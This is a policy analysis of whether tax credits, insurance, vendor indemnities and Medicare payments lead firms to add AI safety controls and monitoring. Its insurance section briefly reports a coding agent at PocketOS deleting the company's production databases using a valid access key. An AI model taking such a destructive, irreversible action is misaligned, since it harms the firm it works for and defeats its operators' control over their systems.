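Arbel and ARI also disagree about how to handle discoveries that rivals can copy. ARI would make developers publish them in return for the credit. Arbel suggests patents with a duty to license the invention to anyone on fair terms and at a modest price. The inventor would earn something when a rival used its work, which could encourage more research than a duty to publish. But licence fees would also make it a little more expensive for other developers to adopt a safer method.

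### Objections to the tax proposals

According to Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledge that tax officials may lack the expertise to tell serious safety work from superficial work, and that companies may lobby for weaker standards or move to countries with lower penalties. They would start their plan with broad kinds of spending that officials can check, such as staff training and tests of how well a model withstands attacks, and improve the definitions later. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour work on capabilities.

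This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but not for a high rate at the start. When officials can check only some controls, a large refund for those can draw money away from better controls that they can't check, as in the earlier example where a 50% refund left society worse off. Arbel's claim that incentives of this kind have little downside is probably true of a low rate on a narrow list of activities, but less so of ARI's broad list.

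Arbel also replies to the worry that developers will spend safety subsidies on capabilities. He argues that they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so devising an elaborate scheme and risking their reputation for a modest subsidy would be irrational. But developers can relabel work as safety without an elaborate scheme, as the earlier example of training a chatbot to stop inventing facts showed. Relabelling also wastes public money even if none of that money goes to capabilities.

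His stronger argument is that a tax credit could change how AI developers use the resources they already have, such as where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or batch of chips. He points to the US tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which went to drug companies that were already well funded and, in his view, changed which projects they chose. However, safety projects have no test of success comparable to a regulator's approval of a drug.

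A shortage of chips could weaken this effect. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes safety research as competing with model development for limited compute, money and researchers. Suppose a batch of chips costs $10 million to run and would bring in $20 million if the developer used it to improve its product. Using it for safety instead would mean giving up that $20 million, while a 25% credit on the running cost would return only $2.5 million. Developers with the most profitable uses for their chips would therefore respond least to the credit.

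Taxes on AI raise measurement problems too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines how firms might avoid such taxes, who would end up paying them and how much innovation they might discourage. It concludes that a tax has to match the harm it is supposed to reduce. For example, a surcharge on every large model would give a developer no reason to make its model safer unless the rate depended on safety.

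### Has any government enacted a credit?

As of September 2025, no tax incentive for AI security audits had got beyond the proposal stage, according to the background to a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about the United States and the United Kingdom, *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a* (2025). Some members of Congress had expressed support for tax incentives for cybersecurity in general. In April 2026, Arbel was still proposing that Congress adopt a tax credit for AI safety research.

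The forecasting question covers only national tax laws that reward companies for passing an independent audit. Grants, lower certification fees and free public testing could also make controls cheaper, particularly for small firms. To show that any such scheme had raised safety spending, researchers would need to compare firms that received support with similar firms that did not, using the same definition of safety for both. Counting applicants or certificates would show only that firms had accepted the support.

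A tax credit for audits would also need enough competent auditors. In January 2025, the UK published a voluntary code for AI security that recommends independent testing. But a government study of the market found that outside auditors struggled to get information from AI companies and to find staff with the right skills. Until that changes, the credit might mainly raise the fees of the few auditors available.

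## Do insurers and vendor indemnities make AI firms add controls?

Some insurers and AI vendors promise to pay for a loss only if the customer keeps certain safeguards in place, which gives the customer a reason to keep them. As of late 2026, though, many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI under their ordinary policies. The closest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. It probably helped spread a few basic controls, but whether it reduced losses is much less clear.

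### Which policies cover AI losses?

A business insurance policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover it, which insurers call *silent cover*. A general liability policy, for example, pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and it covers accidents involving AI unless a clause excludes them. Rosanes reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI in September, which could lead to disputes when customers claim.

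Insurers are now writing exclusions for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard clauses for US insurers, published three for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's clause bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay even if AI use was only alleged. The quoted wording makes no exception for careful customers, so a hospital that checks every AI summary would lose the same cover as one that checks none.

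Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 US states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file the same clause in many states. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it. AIG, for instance, has filed one but says it has no current plans to use it.

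CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A firm needs only one policy to cover a claim, so the table does not show that firms must bear 80% of their AI losses. Many of the combinations probably pair a risk with a policy that nobody would expect to cover it. Cyber policies, for example, usually exclude physical injury and damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. But the table dates from October 2025, and ISO's broadest clause now lets insurers remove coverage for one of the few combinations marked as available, bodily injury under general liability.

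Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that a security failure caused by AI counts as a security failure and that instructions sent through a deepfake count as fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. But a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS used a valid access key to delete the company's production databases. PocketOS might have had no claim because there was no attacker.

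A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer, but doesn't give the deductibles, which would show how much of a small loss the customer pays. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes Cowbell's policy.

| Product | What leads to a payment | Limit or restriction |
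|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI performs worse than an agreed level, such as a maximum error rate | Applies to one defined use of the AI |
| Armilla's AI policy | Poor performance, invented or inaccurate answers, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Excludes customers that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT |
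| Cowbell's AI liability policy, from January 2027 | An agent exceeds its authority, acts without approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output | For small and medium-sized US businesses |

Some of these insurers look at a customer's controls. Munich Re itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it covers, and Beazley's underwriters ask standard questions about how a customer governs its AI before offering cover. A policy like aiSure probably also encourages monitoring, because a customer making a claim must show that performance fell below the agreed level.

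Other conditions limit what the insurer pays without requiring the customer to do anything safer. Some policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. This gives a firm a reason to keep an accurate list of its models, but the firm may also delay replacing a model with a safer version until the insurer agrees. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and an insurer might argue that this exclusion applies to any large language model.

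### Can losing cover make a firm more careful?

CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" and worries that firms will avoid AI if they cannot insure it. But withdrawal also removes the moral hazard that insurance creates. In the worked example, a firm that lost insurance covering 50% of its losses at a fixed premium would raise its spending on controls from $4.05 million back to $10.99 million.

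Losing cover can push a firm to spend more on controls only if the firm knows it has lost it. Many companies don't know, according to Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026). A firm that wrongly believes it has 50% cover would still spend only $4.05 million on controls, and would then have to pay the full $300 million after an accident. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she gains if they replace exclusions with cover. Her claim is still plausible, because insurers can add an exclusion as an extra page in a routine renewal.

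An exclusion can also hurt accident victims. If the firm cannot pay, they lose the money that an insurer would have paid them.

### What cover do the largest developers have?

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is at most a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's own insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

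Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock market listing on 26 October. The company warns in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, though it is consistent with the low limits that insurers offer.

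Insurers' main fear is that a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They normally rely on most customers having few or no losses in a year when one has large losses. Some policies therefore exclude any event in which a single AI failure affects many customers.

Insurance cover of $300 million does little to weaken a developer's incentive to avoid a loss of several billion. It also gives the insurer little influence, since a developer that can pay a billion-dollar settlement on its own can refuse the insurer's demands. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure and which Trout wants to ban.

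### How vendor indemnities work

When insurers exclude a loss, standard contracts mostly prevent the deployer from recovering it from its AI vendor. OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other large developers have comparable terms, according to CSIS. Suppose a hospital pays $130,000 a year for a model and then faces a $5 million claim over a patient's death. Even if the model's error was the sole cause of the death, the hospital could recover at most 2.6% of the claim from the developer. The cap binds only the customer, though, so the patient's family could still sue the developer directly.

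Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise business customers an *indemnity*, meaning they will cover claims that the AI infringed someone's intellectual property. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that some of its indemnities have no upper limit, as Sellers reported.

Vendors have attached conditions to their indemnities. In September 2023, Microsoft announced its Customer Copyright Commitment, promising to defend customers and pay any judgment or settlement if they had used the guardrails and content filters built into its products. OpenAI's indemnity, introduced two months later, excluded customers who had disabled or ignored its filtering and safety features. Vendors can revise such conditions, so a customer's cover depends on the terms in its own contract.

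A hypothetical example shows why the conditions matter. A software company's AI coding assistant has a filter that blocks output too similar to published code. The filter costs the company $20,000 a year in slower work but cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million copyright claim from 2% to 0.2%.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost with the filter on | Expected yearly cost with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
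| No indemnity | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Indemnity without conditions | $20,000 | $0 |
| Indemnity only if the filter is on | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Without an indemnity, the company keeps the filter on. With an unconditional indemnity, it switches the filter off, which is ordinary moral hazard. The conditional indemnity makes the incentive to keep the filter on slightly stronger than it was with no indemnity, because the company would also lose its cover by switching the filter off. It would keep the filter on at any cost up to $40,000, compared with $36,000 without an indemnity.

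The condition protects only the safeguards it names. Suppose a lawyer's review would cost $1,000 a year and save $2,000 by halving the remaining risk of a claim. A company without an indemnity would pay for the review. With the indemnity, the vendor would get the whole saving, so the company would skip it. A filter suits this kind of contract because the vendor runs the software and can probably check whether the customer left the filter on, but cannot easily check how carefully the customer's staff read the output.

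A vendor that has agreed to pay its customers' copyright claims also has a stronger reason to build good filters and license its training data. It has no such contractual reason to prevent the harms that the indemnities exclude. CSIS lists wrongful death, bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks, regulatory fines and harm from an AI acting on its own, among others. The dosing errors at Duke are also among the excluded harms, so a copyright indemnity would have given neither the hospital nor the developer any reason to look for them.

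### Did cyber insurance improve security?

US officials once had high hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. They expected insurers to learn from past claims which controls worked and to offer discounts to customers that used them. Insurers could update their demands each year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

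Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to strengthen security. Insurers could not measure how secure a customer was, so they mostly set premiums by its revenue and industry. Like the fixed premium in the loss-cover model, a premium set this way does not fall when the customer improves its security, so it does nothing to offset moral hazard.

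Insurers tried to assess security with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully report using *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Better checks would have cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers often lacked good evidence about which controls worked. One reason was that the lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case victims used the record in court.

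Insurers could also find it cheaper to reduce payouts through lawyers than through better security. In a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, companies that had suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. An insurer that halved the legal costs would have saved about $535,000 per breach without preventing any breaches.

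Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Critics argue that insurers helped finance this crime by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

Trout, however, argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome these problems. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, and they have come to agree on requiring certain controls. These include multi-factor authentication and *endpoint detection*, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication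 standard.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require common controls such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. Even if they are right about pricing, these requirements could still have an effect, because a firm that must install a control to get any cover has a reason to do so even if its premium never changes. The remaining dispute is over whether insurers can tell that the control works and whether it prevents enough breaches to matter.

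Insurers fairly clearly came to require multi-factor authentication. It is less certain that firms adopted it because of insurers, since the ransomware surge gave uninsured firms the same reason to adopt it. The evidence that insured firms then suffered fewer losses is weaker still. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers keep total claims well below total premiums, but insurers can do this by raising premiums, even if attacks don't fall. For example, an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims could cut its ratio of claims to premiums from 70% to 35% by doubling its premiums while claims stayed the same.

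A simple comparison of insured and uninsured firms could also mislead. Suppose careful firms suffer a breach in 2% of years and careless firms in 6%, whether or not they are insured. If 80% of insured firms are careful but only 40% of uninsured ones are, insured firms will have a breach rate of 2.8% and uninsured firms 4.4%. Insurance would wrongly appear to prevent over a third of breaches. The bias could instead make insurance look less effective than it is, because firms that know they are at high risk are the keenest to buy it.

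Comparing the same firms before and after they buy cover would solve part of this problem. But a firm may add controls just before it applies, so a survey taken at the time of purchase would miss the improvement. Insured firms may also report more incidents because they need to make claims. Neither Schwarcz and Wolff nor Trout bases their argument on such a comparison. The study of monitored drivers mentioned earlier is stronger evidence because it separates drivers' improvement under monitoring from the effect of safer drivers signing up.

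A more convincing study would use policy renewal dates. If an insurer began requiring a control in January, customers renewing that month would have to adopt it several months before similar customers renewing in the autumn. Researchers could scan both groups' systems to see whether the control was in place and working, and then compare their losses.

### Would insurers do better with AI?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure than computer networks because few laws require firms to report AI incidents, AI systems change quickly, and experts have not agreed on which safeguards work best. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its London insurance market in mid-2025 and found that most answers reflected opinions instead of data, and that insurers collected little information on AI use when they sold policies.

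Trout replies that every new risk starts without data, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. He notes that by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time put it at one in 20,000. The insurers judged that rare danger well, but a reactor changes little from one year to the next, while an AI developer may replace its model several times during a single policy.

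Insurers also need access to a model to test it cheaply. According to CSIS, the insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers had restricted their release. Even with access, testing would help an insurer price the risk of a chatbot's wrong answers more than the risk of a rare disaster.

Trout also argues that crudely priced premiums can help. Even if an insurer ignores a developer's controls and sets premiums by company size and scale of AI deployment, the developer pays more as it expands. He thinks this would slow a reckless race, because developers would have to pay now for harm they might cause later. That could reduce the total amount of risky activity. But it would not reward the more careful of two developers of the same size, and with coverage limits of $50 million, the premium would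 reflect only a small fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

The lesson about multi-factor authentication may not carry over to AI either. According to Hinton, Kenneally claims that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. But a 2025 IBM study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff found that, of the surveyed companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI. The IBM figure would show that access controls prevent breaches only if companies without a breach were much more likely to have them, and Kenneally's figure depends on which incidents she counted.

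Many of the people making the case for insurance would profit from it. Trout wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Dattani and Kvist, who founded his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC also published a report, co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. Insurers that believe this have a reason to exclude agents from their ordinary policies, which would create demand for AIUC's product. Kevin Kalinich, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that insurance encourages better behaviour, works for Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover. Schwarcz and Wolff are university professors, but they have a reputational stake in their view because they have published a paper on the failure of cyber insurance, and Wolff has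 also written a book on it.

Even so, advocates and sceptics support some of the same policies. Both want governments to require reports of AI incidents or safeguards, which would give insurers better data. Trout welcomes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which makes large developers report risks and safeguards, and so do Schwarcz and Wolff. The law limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that causes over $1 billion in damage. Schwarcz and Wolff are content with a law that relies on reporting, but Trout wants developers to be liable for catastrophes without proof of carelessness. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) support him, arguing that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their accidents unless the law makes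 them liable.

The case for AI insurance as a safety measure is therefore based on analogies and on what insurers say they require. Neither Trout's essay nor CSIS's account of the specialist market reports how an AI firm's testing, monitoring or security changed after it bought cover. Insurers may already have the baseline data needed to measure such changes. Beazley's questions and Munich Re's evaluations cover a customer's AI before the policy begins, and repeating them a year later would show what had changed.

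## Do health payers' payments for AI cover testing and monitoring?

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals extra for using some AI tools. It generally does not pay separately for a hospital to test those tools on its own patients or monitor them for errors. The hospital pays for this work unless the vendor does it and includes the cost in the tool's price. Medicare usually pays the same whether or not the hospital monitors the AI, unlike the insurers and vendors that attach conditions to their cover.

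### How Medicare pays for a hospital's AI

Medicare pays a hospital a single sum for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness (*FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, 2026). The sum does not change if the hospital uses AI to read a scan during the stay, so the hospital bears the full cost of the tool and of monitoring it.

For outpatient care, Medicare sorts services into payment classes, each with its own rate. It pays separately for some AI analyses, which have a billing code, and treats others as part of a scan or procedure. A service too new to have reliable cost data can go into a temporary *New Technology* class.

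Hospitals receive no direct payment for using many AI tools. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Medicare does not count this as medical care, so the licence is a new cost for the hospital's technology budget. The hospital may recover the money if doctors use the time they save to see more patients, but this extra income gives it no reason to check the notes more carefully.

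### The 65% add-on

Medicare can also top up the fixed sum for an inpatient stay with a temporary *new technology add-on payment*. Since October 2019, this has generally been 65% of whichever is smaller: the cost of the technology, or the amount by which the hospital's cost for the whole case exceeds the standard payment. If the technology costs c, the whole case costs C and the standard payment is D, then

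add-on = 0.65 × min(c, C − D),

or zero if the case costs no more than D.

Suppose the standard payment is $12,000 and an AI tool costs $1,000 per use.

| Cost of the case, including the tool | Excess over the standard payment | Add-on |
|---|---|---|
| $11,800 | None | $0 |
| $12,600 | $600 | $390 |
| $15,000 | $3,000 | $650 |

The formula makes hospitals less sensitive to the tool's price. If the vendor doubled the price to $2,000, the add-on for the most expensive case would also double, to $1,300, so the hospital's own share would rise by only $350. A technology must also add substantial costs to qualify for an add-on. Health policy researcher Amol Navathe told Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania research institute, that this requirement may encourage developers to set high prices.

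The formula also favours monitoring by the vendor over monitoring by the hospital. Suppose monitoring costs $100 per use. If hospital staff do it, the add-on for the $15,000 case stays at $650. If the vendor does it and raises its price to $1,100, the add-on rises to $715, so the monitoring costs the hospital only $35.

The average refund would be much lower than 65%, because the add-on applies only to Medicare patients with costly enough stays. If 30% of uses qualified for the full rate, a hospital that paid its vendor $100,000 for monitoring would get back $19,500. Under the earlier rule for controls that do the same job, the hospital would choose the vendor's monitoring if it were more than about 80% as effective per dollar as the hospital's own. But the vendor might miss faults that local staff would catch, such as the dosing errors at Duke.

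In August 2026, the AI company Aidoc announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for its software that analyses CT scans and flags urgent cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). Hospitals receive the payment when they use the software for eligible inpatient care.

Medicare's inpatient rule for 2027 ends an alternative route to the add-on payment for new technology, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). That route let some devices qualify without showing a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. Ending it should lead to better evidence before Medicare starts paying, but it doesn't fund checks at each hospital afterwards.

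### The Health Tech Investment Act and the 2027 rules

In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the Health Tech Investment Act. Wicklund (2025) reports in *A Path for AI ROI?* that the bill would place AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a New Technology payment class for five years. Device makers and hospitals would use that time to collect data to support a permanent billing code.

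In July 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed something similar through regulation. *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (Auble, 2026) describes a list of 36 billing codes for software that analyses medical data. CMS would move 21 of them from ordinary outpatient classes to New Technology classes, at roughly their current rates. Congress had apparently not passed the senators' bill by then, since CMS was still proposing a temporary policy.

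CMS argued that its ordinary payment classes suit services that use up materials, while the value of this software comes from algorithms that can serve many patients cheaply. It also noted that some hospitals pay for each use and others buy a subscription. A hospital with a flat subscription keeps the whole Medicare payment for each additional scan, so it has a reason to run the software more often. CMS planned to track claims for the software with a new marker, which would show how often hospitals used it but not whether they checked its results.

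CMS released the final outpatient rule on 4 November 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *2027 OPPS Final Rule*, 2026). Vektor Medical (2026) announced that the rule gives its heart-mapping software, vMap, a separate payment. Previously, Medicare could treat vMap as part of the heart procedure it helps doctors plan. A randomised trial of vMap had only recently finished enrolling patients, so separate payment can come before strong evidence of benefit. One company's announcement does not establish that CMS adopted the whole proposal.

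Another rule weakens an indirect link between Medicare payments and AI safety. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Certification required developers to disclose information about their decision-support tools and manage their risks. The new rule, published in October 2026, removes both requirements, and developers will no longer have to submit plans for real-world testing, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Developers may still have duties under FDA rules or their contracts. A hospital that wants test results to compare with its own may have to negotiate for them.

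### Should Medicare pay for results instead?

Sita Kottilil and Navathe argued in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that Medicare should pay for AI according to its benefits, which may require a special payment route. Medicare usually bases prices on what goes into a service, such as a clinician's time and skill. But once a developer has built an AI tool, using it for one more patient costs very little. Navathe told Penn LDI that paying for AI as if a person had done the work could lead to overspending and overuse.

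Like AI tools, drugs are expensive to develop but often cheap to make. But an AI tool can change after Medicare sets its price, so that price may stop matching the tool's value. Navathe therefore wants regulators to set a standard of clinical benefit. One existing option is *Coverage with Evidence Development*, under which Medicare pays for a promising but unproven service only if patients take part in an approved trial or registry. This could make hospitals collect some of the data they need for monitoring. Medicare has seldom used the option because it is complicated to run, and Navathe thinks Congress may need to give CMS new powers.

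Paying hospitals for results would give them a reason to monitor their AI if faults reduced their payments. However, a payer may not be able to detect those faults from the results. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis each year, and an AI warning tool cuts deaths from 100 to 90. If the tool stopped working, the hospital could expect ten more deaths a year. But the yearly total typically varies by about nine through chance alone, so the payer could not reliably detect the failure from one hospital's deaths. Staff might find the fault much sooner by comparing the tool's warnings with patients' diagnoses.

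Prices based on the low cost of using AI could also leave out monitoring. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a workshop of health system leaders, insurers, developers and officials, who wanted payments to start high and fall as use grew and the cost of each use declined. A hospital's monitoring costs may not fall in the same way, because every software update can require new tests. The participants also wanted payments to account for clinicians' work in overseeing AI and assuring its quality, and suggested holding back part of a payment until results were known. These are opinions from a private workshop, which did not test any of the payment designs.

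PHTI considers a Medicare programme called ACCESS the most concrete step towards paying for care that relies on AI. The programme started in July 2026, will run for ten years and ties payment to patients' outcomes. Paying for outcomes may reward monitoring better for a condition such as high blood pressure than in the sepsis example, because clinicians can measure each patient's blood pressure often and notice when treatment is not working.

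### Would hospitals use AI without extra payment?

The main argument for paying now is that hospitals may otherwise leave useful tools unused. Many hospitals, especially non-profit and rural ones, have thin profit margins, and Wicklund expects their executives to avoid new tools unless Medicare pays for them. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the US health department in February 2026 that many rural hospitals and hospitals serving poorer patients lacked the staff to monitor AI, and that many had not deployed any.

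AHA also said existing payments leave out much of the cost of AI. It wants Medicare to count the time clinicians spend checking AI outputs, and the maintenance and testing done after deployment. AHA's members would receive the money, so it has an interest in making the list of costs long. But it argues that vendors should do some of the work and be responsible for keeping their tools accurate.

Better payment may not be enough to get hospitals to adopt AI. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts rewarded them for controlling the cost of care, which should make cost-saving tools attractive. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition. PHTI also mentions the work of retraining staff and redesigning care, and the difficulty of telling which tool produced a saving.

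Per-use payments also work poorly for small hospitals, because much of the cost of monitoring does not depend on the number of patients. Suppose monitoring a tool costs any hospital $100,000 a year, and Medicare adds $20 per use to cover it. A hospital with 10,000 uses would receive $200,000, twice its cost. One with 500 uses would receive $10,000 and have to cover the other $90,000 itself. A grant for monitoring staff would help the small hospital more.

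Hospitals could also share the work of monitoring. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each one. The combined data can show wider trends in performance sooner than one hospital's data could. Paying for a registry like this would probably buy more safety per dollar than paying each small hospital to build its own monitoring system, though local staff would still have to investigate any problems the registry found.

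### Where do hospitals use AI, and how well do they test it?

Insurance claims suggest that separate payments reached few AI tools in their early years. The FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices, but only two had over 10,000 paid claims in four years, according to a 2023 analysis of US claims by Wu and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues. One assessed coronary artery disease and the other diagnosed diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as Medicare for the retinopathy test. Aidoc's add-on and the 2027 rule came later, so use has probably grown since.

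Claims data don't capture AI that has no billing code of its own, such as a warning tool built into a hospital's record software. They also don't show whether or when a hospital tested a tool, because testing doesn't change the claim it submits.

Nong and colleagues' 2025 *Health Affairs* study of 2023 survey data found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run such tests if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. These findings and the earlier figure that 58.1% of hospitals in 2024 monitored AI after installing it suggest that a large minority relied on someone else's checks or on none.

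These surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and one test may be far more thorough than another. AHA reports that 74% of hospitals have several teams responsible for evaluating predictive AI, but a hospital can have several teams without any of them testing a tool on local patients.

The Duke white paper shows how much work is involved. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to:

- keep an inventory of every clinical AI tool and name a person responsible for each;
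- test a tool on local patients, ideally within the workflow where staff will use it;
- decide in advance what level of errors or drift will trigger action;
- prepare a way to continue care if they have to switch the tool off;
- review the risks again when the vendor changes the software.

Hospitals cannot easily leave much of this work to patients or ordinary safety reports. Patients often notice when a hospital makes a mistake but may not know that AI played a part in their care. Duke therefore added an AI flag to its usual safety reporting system, and an AI specialist helps review flagged events.

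The white paper does not estimate what all this costs. Stanford's audit of two models, described earlier, took 115 hours. At that rate, a hospital that audited 50 models every year would need 2,875 hours of work annually, or about one and a half full-time jobs, which would cost $287,500 at $100 an hour. This is a rough estimate, because simple tools need less work and the audit did not include continuous monitoring. Joyce and colleagues suggest relying on user feedback and occasional reviews for low-risk tools, which would lower the cost.

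### Would higher payments lead to more monitoring?

Richer hospitals test their AI more, but higher payments would not necessarily make poorer hospitals do the same. A hospital that builds its own models already employs data scientists, perhaps hired for research, who can test them. Large systems can also spread the cost of one test over many hospitals. Higher Medicare payments would not immediately give a small hospital either advantage, and it might spend the money on nurses or repairs.

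A per-use payment, like a fixed payment, gives a hospital no further reason to monitor an AI tool if the hospital receives it regardless of monitoring. For example, if Medicare pays $50 more per use than the tool costs to run, and the hospital uses it 2,000 times a year, the hospital earns $100,000 whether or not it monitors the tool.

Payment for each use can even discourage a hospital from acting on a problem. If staff in the example found signs of drift and switched the tool off for three months to investigate, the hospital would lose $25,000 in payments.

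Medicare could instead pay only hospitals that monitor their tools. A hospital would then gain financially from monitoring if it cost less than the $100,000 plus whatever the hospital saved by preventing errors. But Medicare would have to define what counts as monitoring, and a hospital might choose the cheapest programme that met the definition.

Joyce and colleagues suggest using Medicare's quality measures, which already affect hospital payments, to reward AI risk management. The measures would need to cover what happens after deployment. Bryan Health, one of the health systems in their white paper, has five groups that each use a 12-question assessment to review proposed AI tools. In March 2026, Bryan was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools in use. A measure that counted completed assessments would have rewarded Bryan's careful review without showing whether the tools'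 performance later drifted.

The surveys and claims data above do not follow the same hospitals through a change in payment, so they cannot show how such a change affects monitoring. Researchers could study this with the new payment for vMap. They could record how hospitals that already use vMap check its results before January 2027 and again a year later, then compare them with hospitals using similar software for which payment did not change.

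## What happened where safety or research spending outside AI was part-funded?

Part-funding has changed how firms outside AI behave, though few studies measure safety itself. In Ohio, injury claims fell by about two thirds among workers whose employers bought safety equipment with a grant, but the study had no control group. In the UK, each pound of tax relief led smaller firms to spend roughly three or four pounds more on research. In China, about a quarter of the research spending that firms reported was other expenses relabelled as research. Two US cybersecurity schemes have a weaker record, because an audit of one did not measure security and the other was slow to have any effect.

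### Ohio's grants for safety equipment

Ohio's state-run workers' compensation insurer pays medical costs and lost wages for about two thirds of the state's workers if they are hurt at work. Since 1999 it has also helped employers buy equipment that prevents injuries, such as lifting machines, machine guards and slip-resistant floors. Until 2009 it paid $2 to $4 for each dollar the employer paid, or 67% to 80% of the combined amount, up to $40,000 per grant. The insurer's consultants inspected the workplace beforehand and later checked that the employer had installed the equipment.

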